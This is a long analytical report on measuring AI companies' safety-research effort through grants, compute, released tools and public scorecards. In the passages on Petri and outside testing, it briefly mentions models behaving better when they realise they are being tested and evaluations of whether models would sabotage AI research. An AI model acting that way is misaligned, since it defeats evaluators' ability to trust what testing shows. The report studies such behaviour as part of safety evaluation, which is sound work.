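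The dollar value also doesn't show whether the researcher could have bought the same access. Anthropic's scheme excludes models that aren't public, the AI Safety Fund pays only for research on models already in use, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with public APIs and open models. These programmes are therefore little help to researchers studying whether an unreleased model deceives its testers. Embedded evaluators may get access to unreleased models, but they get it as assessors rather than as grant recipients.

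Early access to a model can be worth more than its cost suggests. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has let selected researchers use Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. The computation probably cost little, but researchers could not have used a grant to buy the same access elsewhere. For contributions like this, a record of who used which model, for how long and under what restrictions would be more useful than an estimate in dollars.

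Data may matter more than money or credits in some fields. OpenAI's teen programme gives preference to studies involving ChatGPT, but the call for proposals doesn't offer any records of how teenagers use ChatGPT, and applicants have to show that they can find their own participants. Suitable records might improve a study more than a larger grant would. They would cost OpenAI little, although sharing them would raise serious privacy problems.

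### Company, foundation and staff money

OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, pays for the teen grants. OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, is a separate donor, and its largest finished programmes are unrelated to safety research. OpenAI promised $50 million for nonprofits in July 2025, and the Foundation had awarded $40.5 million by December, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* accounts for the remaining $9.5 million. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 organisations that provide community services, arts and local journalism.

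In 2026 the company itself announced $15.5 million in cash for the Alignment Project, the two programmes on young people and the policy projects. Including that year's Foundation grants, none of which were for safety research, would raise the total to $65.5 million.

The Foundation could matter much more later. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI, but as of December 2025 it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. Even 1% of that would be $250 million. Some of the $25 billion may well pay for safety research, but the company made the open-ended pledges, and a grant from its nonprofit arm doesn't show how the company divides its own resources.

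Gifts from staff should be counted separately. If an employee sells shares and gives $5 million to an alignment charity, the field gains that money, but the employer has spent nothing. Only money that the employer adds to the gift counts as company effort. Anthropic's planned fund, which is to receive 5% of the company's stock, will be harder to classify because the company supplies the stock, but nobody outside benefits until the fund pays out.

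### A grant compared with the company's costs

OpenAI announced its Alignment Project grant on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). The grant equals 0.015% of the $50 billion the company planned to spend on compute that year, or about 80 minutes of that spending. The company's 2026 cash grants listed above total $15.5 million, or about 0.03%. The grants are an even smaller share of OpenAI's total costs, which also include salaries.

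A sum this small is weak evidence that OpenAI prioritises safety research, because the company gave up very little to pay it. But the percentage doesn't measure how much safety research OpenAI does internally, since the grant would be the same size whether the company gave alignment 0.1% of its compute or 10%.

Companies also have a decent reason to do most of their safety research themselves. OpenAI argues that outsiders often struggle to do work that depends on the most advanced models and a lot of compute, while laboratories have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. Much of that other research is cheap. If the whole £27 million went to the Alignment Project's first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 of them, which is a substantial amount of theoretical research, although the same money would buy very little computing.

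The grant looks much larger compared with the cost of safety staff. If each of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be $100 million, and the grant would equal 7.5% of that. This is 500 times the equivalent percentage for compute.

If OpenAI had paid for all of the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in 2024, they would have been about 0.15% of its reported cloud spending that year. That is ten times the share for the Alignment Project grant, even though the Alignment Project grant is only a quarter smaller. The difference in size would be less if Schmidt paid for much of the Fast Grants programme.

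### Who chooses the research and controls the results

A company that pays for outside research can influence it by choosing the topics and the researchers, or by controlling what they publish. OpenAI has kept a good deal of influence over the teen grants. A panel of its own experts and advisers reviews the proposals, partly for how well they complement the company's internal research agenda. Every recipient must send OpenAI a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages publication but doesn't require it, so the public might never see an unwelcome result.

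OpenAI also scores proposals on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical commentary, accepts that the money is real and the questions are good, but objects to the timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, three weeks before it invited proposals. Research that starts after a launch can't inform the decision to launch, although it can still change later versions.

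The $2 million for research on AI and children has stricter terms. Research teams keep control of their conclusions, and OpenAI says findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. OpenAI agreed to these terms only two months after making publication optional for the teen grants, so it makes more sense to judge independence by programme than by sponsor.

OpenAI gave up most of its control over the Alignment Project grant. It says the money doesn't influence the selection process, in which the institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and sent them to expert reviewers. OpenAI's one remaining link is Zico Kolter, the board member who testified about its safety staff and one of the seven listed advisers who guide the project's research focus. He probably has little influence over which projects get money, because he is only one adviser and the review process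 is separate.

The AI Safety Fund has become less separate from its sponsors. Its *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals, promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them wouldn't disqualify applicants. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the corporate sponsors founded, now manages the fund directly. The promise may still hold, but applicants no longer have an outside administrator to enforce it.

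Independent grants can also pay for research that a company has little reason to do itself. The Alignment Project funds LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system with a component trained to act as little as possible on its own, while the large developers are selling agents. In another of its projects, economists from Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. OpenAI itself argues that today's dominant methods may not keep working as AI advances, which would make research based on different assumptions especially valuable. A sponsor that steered its grants towards its existing research agenda would lose much of that benefit.

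Anthropic's fellowships are closer to an extension of its own research. Its staff mentor the fellows, their projects must fit its research priorities, and it presented the first cohort as a way to speed up progress on those priorities. The fellows are therefore less independent than the Alignment Project's recipients, but their projects are better evidence of which safety problems Anthropic wants to solve.

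## Releases of safety tools

Anthropic's fellows have also produced software, including Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025. Petri is an open-source set of tests for deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. An outsider can easily count this work more than once, because the fellows' stipends count as grants, any paper about the tool as a publication, and the software as a release.

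A safety tool is something other people can use to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour in an AI model. Auditing and evaluation software tests what a model does, while interpretability resources help researchers see what happens inside it. Classifiers flag harmful content so that a product can block it.

| Tool | Developer | What it does | Latest development | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
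| Petri | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Tests a model in many simulated situations | Version 3.0 and handover, May 2026 | None |
| Bloom | Anthropic | Tests one chosen behaviour in depth | Works with Petri since version 3.0 | None |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Shows which concepts are active inside Google's Gemma models | Second version, December 2025 | Compute and storage for the first version, storage for the second |
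| Llama Guard | Meta | Labels content as safe or unsafe | Version 4, April 2025 | None |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Labels content under a policy the user writes | Policies for protecting teenagers, March 2026 | None |

### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope is the only one of these tools whose developer has published enough to estimate what it took to make. It is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into recognisable parts. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each list from a few of them. If x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one and f the weights on the dictionary entries, training minimises

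‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term penalises poor copies. The second counts the entries in use, and a larger λ makes the network use fewer. Researchers then read the passages that activate an entry and work out what it stands for. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of an entry that responds to idioms.

The project took a lot of compute because Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, at three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, in several dictionary sizes and with several values of λ. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), this took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill around 1,100 20-terabyte hard drives.

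Outsiders can check the compute figure because the autoencoders' sizes are public. An autoencoder with M dictionary entries for lists of n numbers has about 2nM parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. One of the larger autoencoders for the nine-billion-parameter model has n = 3,584 and M = 131,072, and the team trained it on 8 billion tokens, which took about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training every size in the report at five values of λ each would take about 6 × 10²² operations. By the same rule, GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³, so the total is about 19% of GPT-3's training compute, very close to the stated figure.

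The Gemma Scope files therefore show the minimum effort Google DeepMind put in, regardless of what the company said about them. It could not have made them by this method with much less computation. The close match also suggests that the stated figure leaves out most of the failed runs and early experiments, in which case the true total was higher.

But the minimum is small for a company of this size. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 44,000 hours to do the same work, costing around $110,000 at $2.50 an hour. Google used its own chips, so this is only a guide to scale. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's chips could finish the job in under three minutes. With a tenth as many chips in mid-2024, it would have taken less than half an hour.

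In its announcement, Google DeepMind put the same compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Either percentage is less impressive when compared with everything else the company was training.

Labour probably cost more than compute. The report's list of contributions names the seven people who did most of the technical work but doesn't include how long they spent on it. If each spent four months at a salary of $500,000 a year (both invented figures), their time would have cost about $1.2 million, roughly ten times as much as the compute.

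The storage figure depends partly on whether a team saves activations or regenerates them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A team that regenerated them for every run would report very little storage and more compute for the same autoencoders.

### A bigger release with fewer people

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope that covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 models. The new version required about 110 petabytes of storage, nearly five times as much as the first, and the team trained over a trillion parameters. The company did not publish a compute total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) credits most of the project to one person, Callum McDougall, who adapted the code that a larger team had written for the first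 version.

An outsider judging by storage would conclude that effort rose fivefold between the two releases, but the number of people involved would suggest that it fell. The second release probably took less work because it could reuse the code written for the first.

Gemma Scope 2 also came after the team had lost much of its enthusiasm for autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same group, had tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A much simpler method, the linear probe, did better. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, and it was nearly perfect even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, repeated this.

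Ranking the interests of Nanda's team by the size of its releases would have given the wrong order. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a move towards work that the team could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals. Much of that work may need few resources and leave little to release. Linear probes are an extreme case, since each is a single list of numbers.

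Google's latest release still covers Gemma 3. Decode Research, an outside group, released autoencoders for the newer Gemma 4 in May 2026, and they are listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools. They show that the method still has users, but they don't count as effort by Google.

### Tools with no published cost

Petri uses one AI model to test another. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates a situation, such as a job in which the tested model comes across evidence of wrongdoing. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. Bloom examines a single behaviour in more depth.

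The cost of running Petri is easy to estimate. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran each model through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, producing 362 conversations, and three judges scored each one. If a conversation and its judging cost $5, testing a model costs about $1,800. The cost of building Petri is harder to estimate. Anthropic wrote that most of the time spent on new scenarios goes into thinking up situations and behaviours to test, and the finished software has no record of those hours. Two fellows could have built the first version in a few months, or a dozen employees could have helped them. Unlike Gemma Scope, Petri has no table of sizes from which to estimate the effort.

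Classifiers are even harder to interpret, because a company may need them for its own products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then output whether the content breaks the policy and why. A gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating. OpenAI first developed the approach for its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it uses on products including its Sora 2 video generator.

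OpenAI would have paid for Safety Reasoner whether or not it released anything. For the release, OpenAI also made versions that outsiders could run and spent months on testing and documentation with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools. Only this extra work is clearly a contribution to the field, and OpenAI has not quantified it.

According to the announcement, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, presumably the total for the product in question. This compute went to running a filter, so, like the monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026, it was mostly not research.

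A classifier's size is also a poor guide to its cost. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has about 120 billion parameters, but OpenAI made it by further training an existing open model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger model it already had. In both cases the expensive part was a general-purpose model built for other reasons.

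Meta also had a commercial reason to release Llama Guard. Businesses that downloaded the open Llama models had to filter harmful content themselves, and a free filter made the models easier to adopt. That reason weakened in April 2026, when Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model, as *Life After Llama* describes. Meta does not appear to have released a Llama Guard 5.

Meta continued its safety work. In the same month, the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented a revised framework for severe risks and a safety report on Muse Spark. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep its filters there too, so a change in business strategy can end a series of releases even if the safety team does as much work as before.

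### Signs of effort after release

Maintenance is good evidence of effort because it takes staff time and attracts little publicity. The content of the updates matters more than their number. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios and tackled the research problem that models often realise they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic rewrote existing scenarios and added a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these two changes produced a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Meridian Labs' change log for later versions mostly lists engineering improvements, such as saving repeated results and displaying transcripts better. These are useful, but each probably took days rather than months.

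Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). (It is a different organisation from the Meridian Institute, which used to run the AI Safety Fund.) Anthropic's reason was that results would be more credible if no AI developer controlled the tool. That reason is sound, and a company that wanted to tilt the results in its favour would be unlikely to give up control. But a handover is also a way to stop paying for maintenance. Unless Anthropic keeps contributing staff or money, later updates measure Meridian Labs' effort, and anyone who credits them to Anthropic will overstate what Anthropic does.

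Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this use in its own safety reports shows that the tool is more than a publicity exercise. Petri raises the same doubt as OpenAI's filter, since Anthropic evidently needed such a tool anyway. But testing a model for deception is narrow safety research or close to it, whereas blocking forbidden images is mainly a product safeguard. Safety research counts toward a pledge to do it even if the company also benefits.

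Serious use by outsiders is some evidence of a tool's quality. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research, and an evaluator with its own experts is unlikely to rely on a careless release. Outside research also uses Gemma Scope 2, including *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (2026)*, which studies how further training changes a model. Outside use can't show how much effort went into a tool, but it does make it less likely that the company rushed it out just to have something to announce.

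### Downloads and usefulness

Download counts are public and precise, but they measure demand rather than effort. A classifier that thousands of businesses build into their products will have far more downloads than an interpretability resource for a few hundred specialists, even if the resource took more work. Automated systems also inflate the counts. A testing program that fetches a new copy every night adds 365 downloads a year for one user. A count may also be missing. The Hugging Face landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* contains none of the files and lists its downloads as not tracked.

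For the field, a safety tool's usefulness matters more than the effort behind it. If two fellows build a test in four months and every laboratory adopts it, the field gains more than it would from a large archive of stored activations. OpenAI's follow-up to gpt-oss-safeguard, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), is a set of written policies for protecting teenagers. Writing them may have taken a few people a few weeks, but they could still keep hundreds of small developers from doing the job badly.

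But a cheap tool, however useful, is weak evidence that a company has kept a promise to "prioritize" or "invest in" research.

Tools that take many resources to build can also work poorly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The method may work better on real models, but either way the resources spent on Gemma Scope still count as effort.

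## Scorecards that combine several measures

Papers, tools and grants each show part of what a company does for safety, and several groups have tried to combine this evidence into one score. They break a promise into questions, decide what would count as a good answer, look for evidence and award points. This turns a vague promise into a number that anyone can compare across companies, but the number depends on many decisions that the promise left open, such as how much weight to give each kind of work.

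### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

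OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The published averages differ. An earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives 52%, while the conference proceedings give 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The 53.3% is the best figure, because it agrees with the averages that the proceedings give for each group of signatories. (The individual scores listed there average only 52.5%, apparently because of a misprint. Adobe's score appears as 36.7%, but the group averages imply 50%.)

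Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial. But two people awarding points at random, at the overall rate of 53%, would agree about half the time, so the scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Because they disagreed on about seven indicators per company, the order of companies with similar scores means little, including OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic.

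The commitment to prioritise research accounts for four of the 30 points:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| Advance AI safety research | 4 to 13, including OpenAI |
| Advance privacy | 4 to 13, including OpenAI |
| Protect children | 4 to 13, including OpenAI and Meta |

The paper lists these three indicators neither among those that nearly every company met nor among those that hardly any met, which implies the ranges. OpenAI earned three of the four points, missing only the one for trust and safety teams.

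That indicator is the only one of the four that touches on resources. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Google and Inflection earned it because they had built trust and safety checks into their launch preparations and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. This is evidence that the teams had authority, but it doesn't show how much staff or money they had. Inflection, which scored only 36.7% overall, earned the point and OpenAI did not, but that doesn't mean Inflection had the larger team.

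The research promise in the first White House commitment earns no points, because that commitment's three indicators are all about red-teaming. So a company that did no AI safety research could still score 29 out of 30. Eight companies received all four points for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Four points is also the most a company could earn for keeping its entire research pledge.

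### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a fixed points system. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the domains in their own fields from A+ to F, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

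On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic received 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Two of the 37 indicators concern research effort, and both are in the Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. One is a count of papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute extended it from July 2025 to May 2026 and added companies.

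| Company | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | F |

The other indicator covers support for outside researchers through mentoring, funding and access to models. The evidence for it is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's entry includes its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, while Anthropic's includes API credits that are usually worth $1,000 per researcher. Google DeepMind's entry describes a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but the institute's source for this is a listing on another organisation's website rather than anything from Google. The institute also credits Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai with "de facto deep access" because outsiders can download their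 models. These companies may well have released the models for commercial reasons, in which case the releases are weak evidence of safety effort.

If an expert gave the four indicators in this domain equal weight, the two on research would make up half of the domain grade and a twelfth of the overall grade. If a company doubled its safety research and the experts raised its Existential Safety grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.17, less than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

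Changes in the overall grade are therefore a poor guide to research pledges. When the July grades came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the leading developers had weakened key commitments. But the reviewers were criticising changes to promises to pause development, and a company can weaken those promises while increasing its safety research.

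The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. One question asks for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team, which comes closer to measuring effort than anything else in the Index. Companies had to count each person only once and distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on product safety.

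Companies' answers to the question had been little more informative in 2025. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported four people, OpenAI gave no number, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) replied that the matter was confidential. In the December edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people. Its later figure of "10+" may not reflect a cut, since the December figure also included its evaluation and post-training teams.

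### One paper or a hundred

A yes-or-no indicator records whether a company does any safety work, not how much. If one safety paper were enough to earn the point, Google DeepMind and Meta would score the same, although the Future of Life Institute's list has 24 papers from Google DeepMind and five from Meta in 2023 and 2024. A company could also cut its safety team from 100 people to five and keep its score, as long as the remaining five published something.

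Such a question also rewards companies for doing a little of everything on the list. Under Wang and colleagues' system, the first paper adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's total, and further papers add nothing.

Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators are "potentially reductive", but they chose them because narrow questions leave less room for opinion. They note that others could combine many small indicators into a finer scale. For instance, a scorecard could give separate points for publishing one, ten and fifty safety papers. Doing the same for staff or compute would require companies to publish the figures.

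They also set a low bar because the commitments were vague, giving points for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By the same rule, a company could earn the safety research point even if it moved most of its safety researchers to other work.

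The experts who grade the AI Safety Index see the number of papers, so they can consider quantity. The institute reports that the three leading companies scored above the rest in Existential Safety only because of their longer records of research and support for outsiders. But the grades follow the paper counts only loosely. Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI but a lower grade, and Meta, with nine papers, received the same F as DeepSeek, which has none.

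The grading scale explains much of this. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards and research plans, and an F means the company has no credible strategy. These criteria don't measure whether a company has kept a promise to invest in research. They are a reasonable way to judge whether it is prepared for dangerous AI, since a hundred papers on the wrong problems wouldn't help much.

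### Low effort and low disclosure

In Wang and colleagues' system, a zero means that their search found no sufficient evidence in a company's public documents. It doesn't mean that the company did nothing. For safety research, the possible cases look like this:

| | Company publishes evidence | Company publishes no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Much safety research | 1 point | 0 points |
| A little safety research | 1 point | 0 points |
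| No safety research | Not possible if the evidence is honest | 0 points |

The score depends on the evidence that scorers find, and they can miss even published evidence because companies delete documents or bury them deep in their websites. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool in addition to their own reading, but they acknowledge that their collection is incomplete. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, so its record is easier to find than the same record would be at a company without such a page.

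The Future of Life Institute lists the same difficulty among the limitations of its Index. Meta did not answer the survey for the December 2025 edition but answered the next one, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in December but didn't answer the next survey, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai answered both surveys, and its grade still fell from D to D-. Meta also published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over sexual images made with its Grok model, so the grades don't show how much of Meta's rise or xAI's fall came from disclosure alone.

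Answering the survey also counts directly, as one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Another indicator in that domain covers the commitments companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Companies without a safety framework received some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing such commitments. A company can therefore improve its grade by making a promise, which makes the grade less useful for checking whether the company keeps its promises.

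Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on what they disclose, even though only one of the commitments requires disclosure. The companies made all their promises publicly, have spoken in favour of transparency, and signed a document whose stated aims include earning public trust. On this view, making a promise to the public creates some duty to tell the public what resulted. Scoring only official disclosures is also fair in one respect, since each company controls the evidence and can raise its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues think most companies could publish more without harming their business or security.

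This is a good argument for criticising a company that publishes nothing, but a weaker one for treating the score as an estimate of effort, because a company may do the work and still fail in its duty to disclose it. The problem is clearest in security research. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing such protections in full could weaken them.

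A third scorecard explicitly measures disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. Some questions cover the resources used to build a model, including data and compute, so full answers could supply the total against which to compare safety compute. But developers earn points for answering, whatever the answer is, so on a question about how a company divides its compute, a developer that reported giving 1% to safety would score the same as one that reported 20%.

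A company's business model seems to affect how much it reveals about these resources. According to the project website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell only to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" questions, which cover how developers build their models. Participation also varies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

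### Whether the rankings agree

| Company | Wang and colleagues (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3%, 1st of 16 | Middle of 13 | 2.28, 2nd of 9 |
| Anthropic | 80.0%, 2nd | Middle | 2.66, 1st |
| Google | 76.7%, 3rd | Middle | 2.01, 3rd (as Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 66.7%, joint 5th | Middle | 1.32, 4th |
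| IBM | 53.3%, 7th | 95 out of 100, 1st | Not scored |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 out of 100, joint last | 0.65, 7th |

Wang and colleagues' ranking and the AI Safety Index have only four companies in common, and they put those four in the same order except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ordering of four companies would match another ranking at least this closely one time in six.

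The Transparency Index gives a very different result from Wang and colleagues' ranking. Six companies appear in both, and IBM comes first among them in the Transparency Index and last in the other. The remaining five all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking. Membership helped directly, since it was the main way to earn the point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Both rankings could still be right, since IBM could be very open about how it builds its models while doing less than OpenAI on the White House's list.

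Agreement between scorecards would also prove less than it appears to, because they aren't independent. All three depend heavily on what companies publish. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House scores and the Transparency Index, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index's 2023 edition. The Future of Life Institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, and took its original list of papers from AI Lab Watch. If that list omitted ten OpenAI papers, any scorecard that reused it would omit them too, and the matching results would wrongly seem to confirm each other.

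When scorecards built this way agree, the safest conclusion is that some companies consistently publish more about safety than others. Publishing more may well go with greater effort, since a company with no safety researchers has little to publish. But a large company with a capable policy department can also produce many documents. A better test would compare a public ranking with a ranking by staff or compute, based on figures that an embedded evaluator had checked inside the same companies. If the two rankings matched across ten or more companies, outsiders would have good reason to treat the public one as a guide to effort.

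## How similar measures performed in other industries

Nobody has published a comparison between a public measure of AI safety research and the staff or compute behind it. In other fields, researchers have compared similar measures with spending, tax records or emissions. Their results give some idea of how far to trust paper counts, missing figures, safety labels and signatures on a pledge.

### Patents and research spending

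A patent count, like a paper count, is public and easy to compile, and it gives a trivial item the same weight as a major one. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, Griliches (1990) reviewed studies that compared companies' patents with their spending on research and development (R&D). The studies measured the relation with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.

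Across firms, the median R² between R&D spending and patents was about 0.9, so a firm that spent much more on R&D than another nearly always had many more patents. The relation was still visible after dividing both figures by each firm's assets, so firm size doesn't fully explain it. Within one firm over time, the median R² was only about 0.3. The estimates Griliches reports imply that a firm that doubled its R&D would get only about 23% to 52% more patents. The true effect may be larger, because much of the yearly change in R&D spending has little to do with patentable work.

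A hypothetical example shows why the two results differ. Suppose one company has 20 safety researchers and another has 200, each researcher publishes an average of half a paper a year, and chance can raise or lower either company's total by five. The companies publish about 10 and 100 papers, a difference too large for chance to obscure. If the larger company then hires ten more researchers, its expected total rises by only five papers, an increase that chance could cancel or double.

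Patents are also a poor guide to the timing of spending, because firms tend to apply for them early in a project but spend most of the money later, on development. A safety team's papers would have the same problem if the team published an idea after a small test and then spent a year scaling it up.

The weak result matters most for pledges, because checking whether a company did more after signing means comparing that company's effort at different times.

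Comparing AI companies with each other may not work much better. One of the main patent samples had about 2,500 manufacturing firms, from tiny to giant, but only a few companies build leading AI models. On the Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers, Anthropic's lead over Mistral is large enough to be informative, but its lead of six papers over Google DeepMind could easily be due to chance.

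Griliches was mainly interested in patents as a measure of new knowledge, which is a different use from checking a pledge. In his simplest model, R is research spending, K is the knowledge it produces and P is the number of patents:

K = R + u

P = aK + v = aR + au + v

A company's patent count reflects luck in research as well as other factors that affect patenting. An economist who wants to measure what the company discovered has to treat only those other factors as error. Someone checking a promise to invest wants to know what the company spent, so luck is a source of error too. By this reasoning, a paper count is a better guide to what a company discovered than to what it spent.

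Small firms also had more patents per dollar of R&D. This was partly because they didn't report their informal research as R&D, and partly because the samples included only the unusually successful small firms that had listed their shares. The ratio of safety papers to researchers may vary with company size too.

Classification has also distorted patent counts. A unit of the US Patent Office once counted engine patents under both cars and aircraft. As a result, Japan's aircraft patents appeared to be growing fast when its aircraft industry was still rudimentary, though nearly all of them were for car engines. A count of safety research that includes every paper on learning from human feedback could be inflated in the same way.

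Patents have to pass a legal test, in which an examiner decides whether the invention is new and useful. Griliches thought the standard was not very high, and probably close to that of most scientific journals. The US patent office granted about two-thirds of applications, compared with 35% in Germany and over 90% in France. Safety papers don't have even this test. Peer reviewers, where there are any, judge whether the work is sound, but nobody has to approve the label "safety".

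The larger difference is that many firms report R&D spending in their accounts, so economists could check patents against it. Nobody can calculate the same R² for safety papers without figures on safety spending, so the 0.9 for patents is a reason to try the comparison but doesn't show how it would turn out. Even patent statistics are still debated. Three decades after Griliches, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still described their uses and limits as a core issue.

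### Firms that report no research spending

Many firms leave R&D out of their accounts. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, used patent records to check whether these firms really did no research, and found that 10.5% of them applied for and received patents. Excluding the most active 5–10% of firms that reported R&D, the reporting firms had patent filings similar to those of this group.

A blank R&D figure also meant something different from a reported zero. Koh and Reeb, quoted in the textbook chapter *Financial statements*, found that firms that left the figure blank filed about 14 times as many patent applications as similar firms that reported zero.

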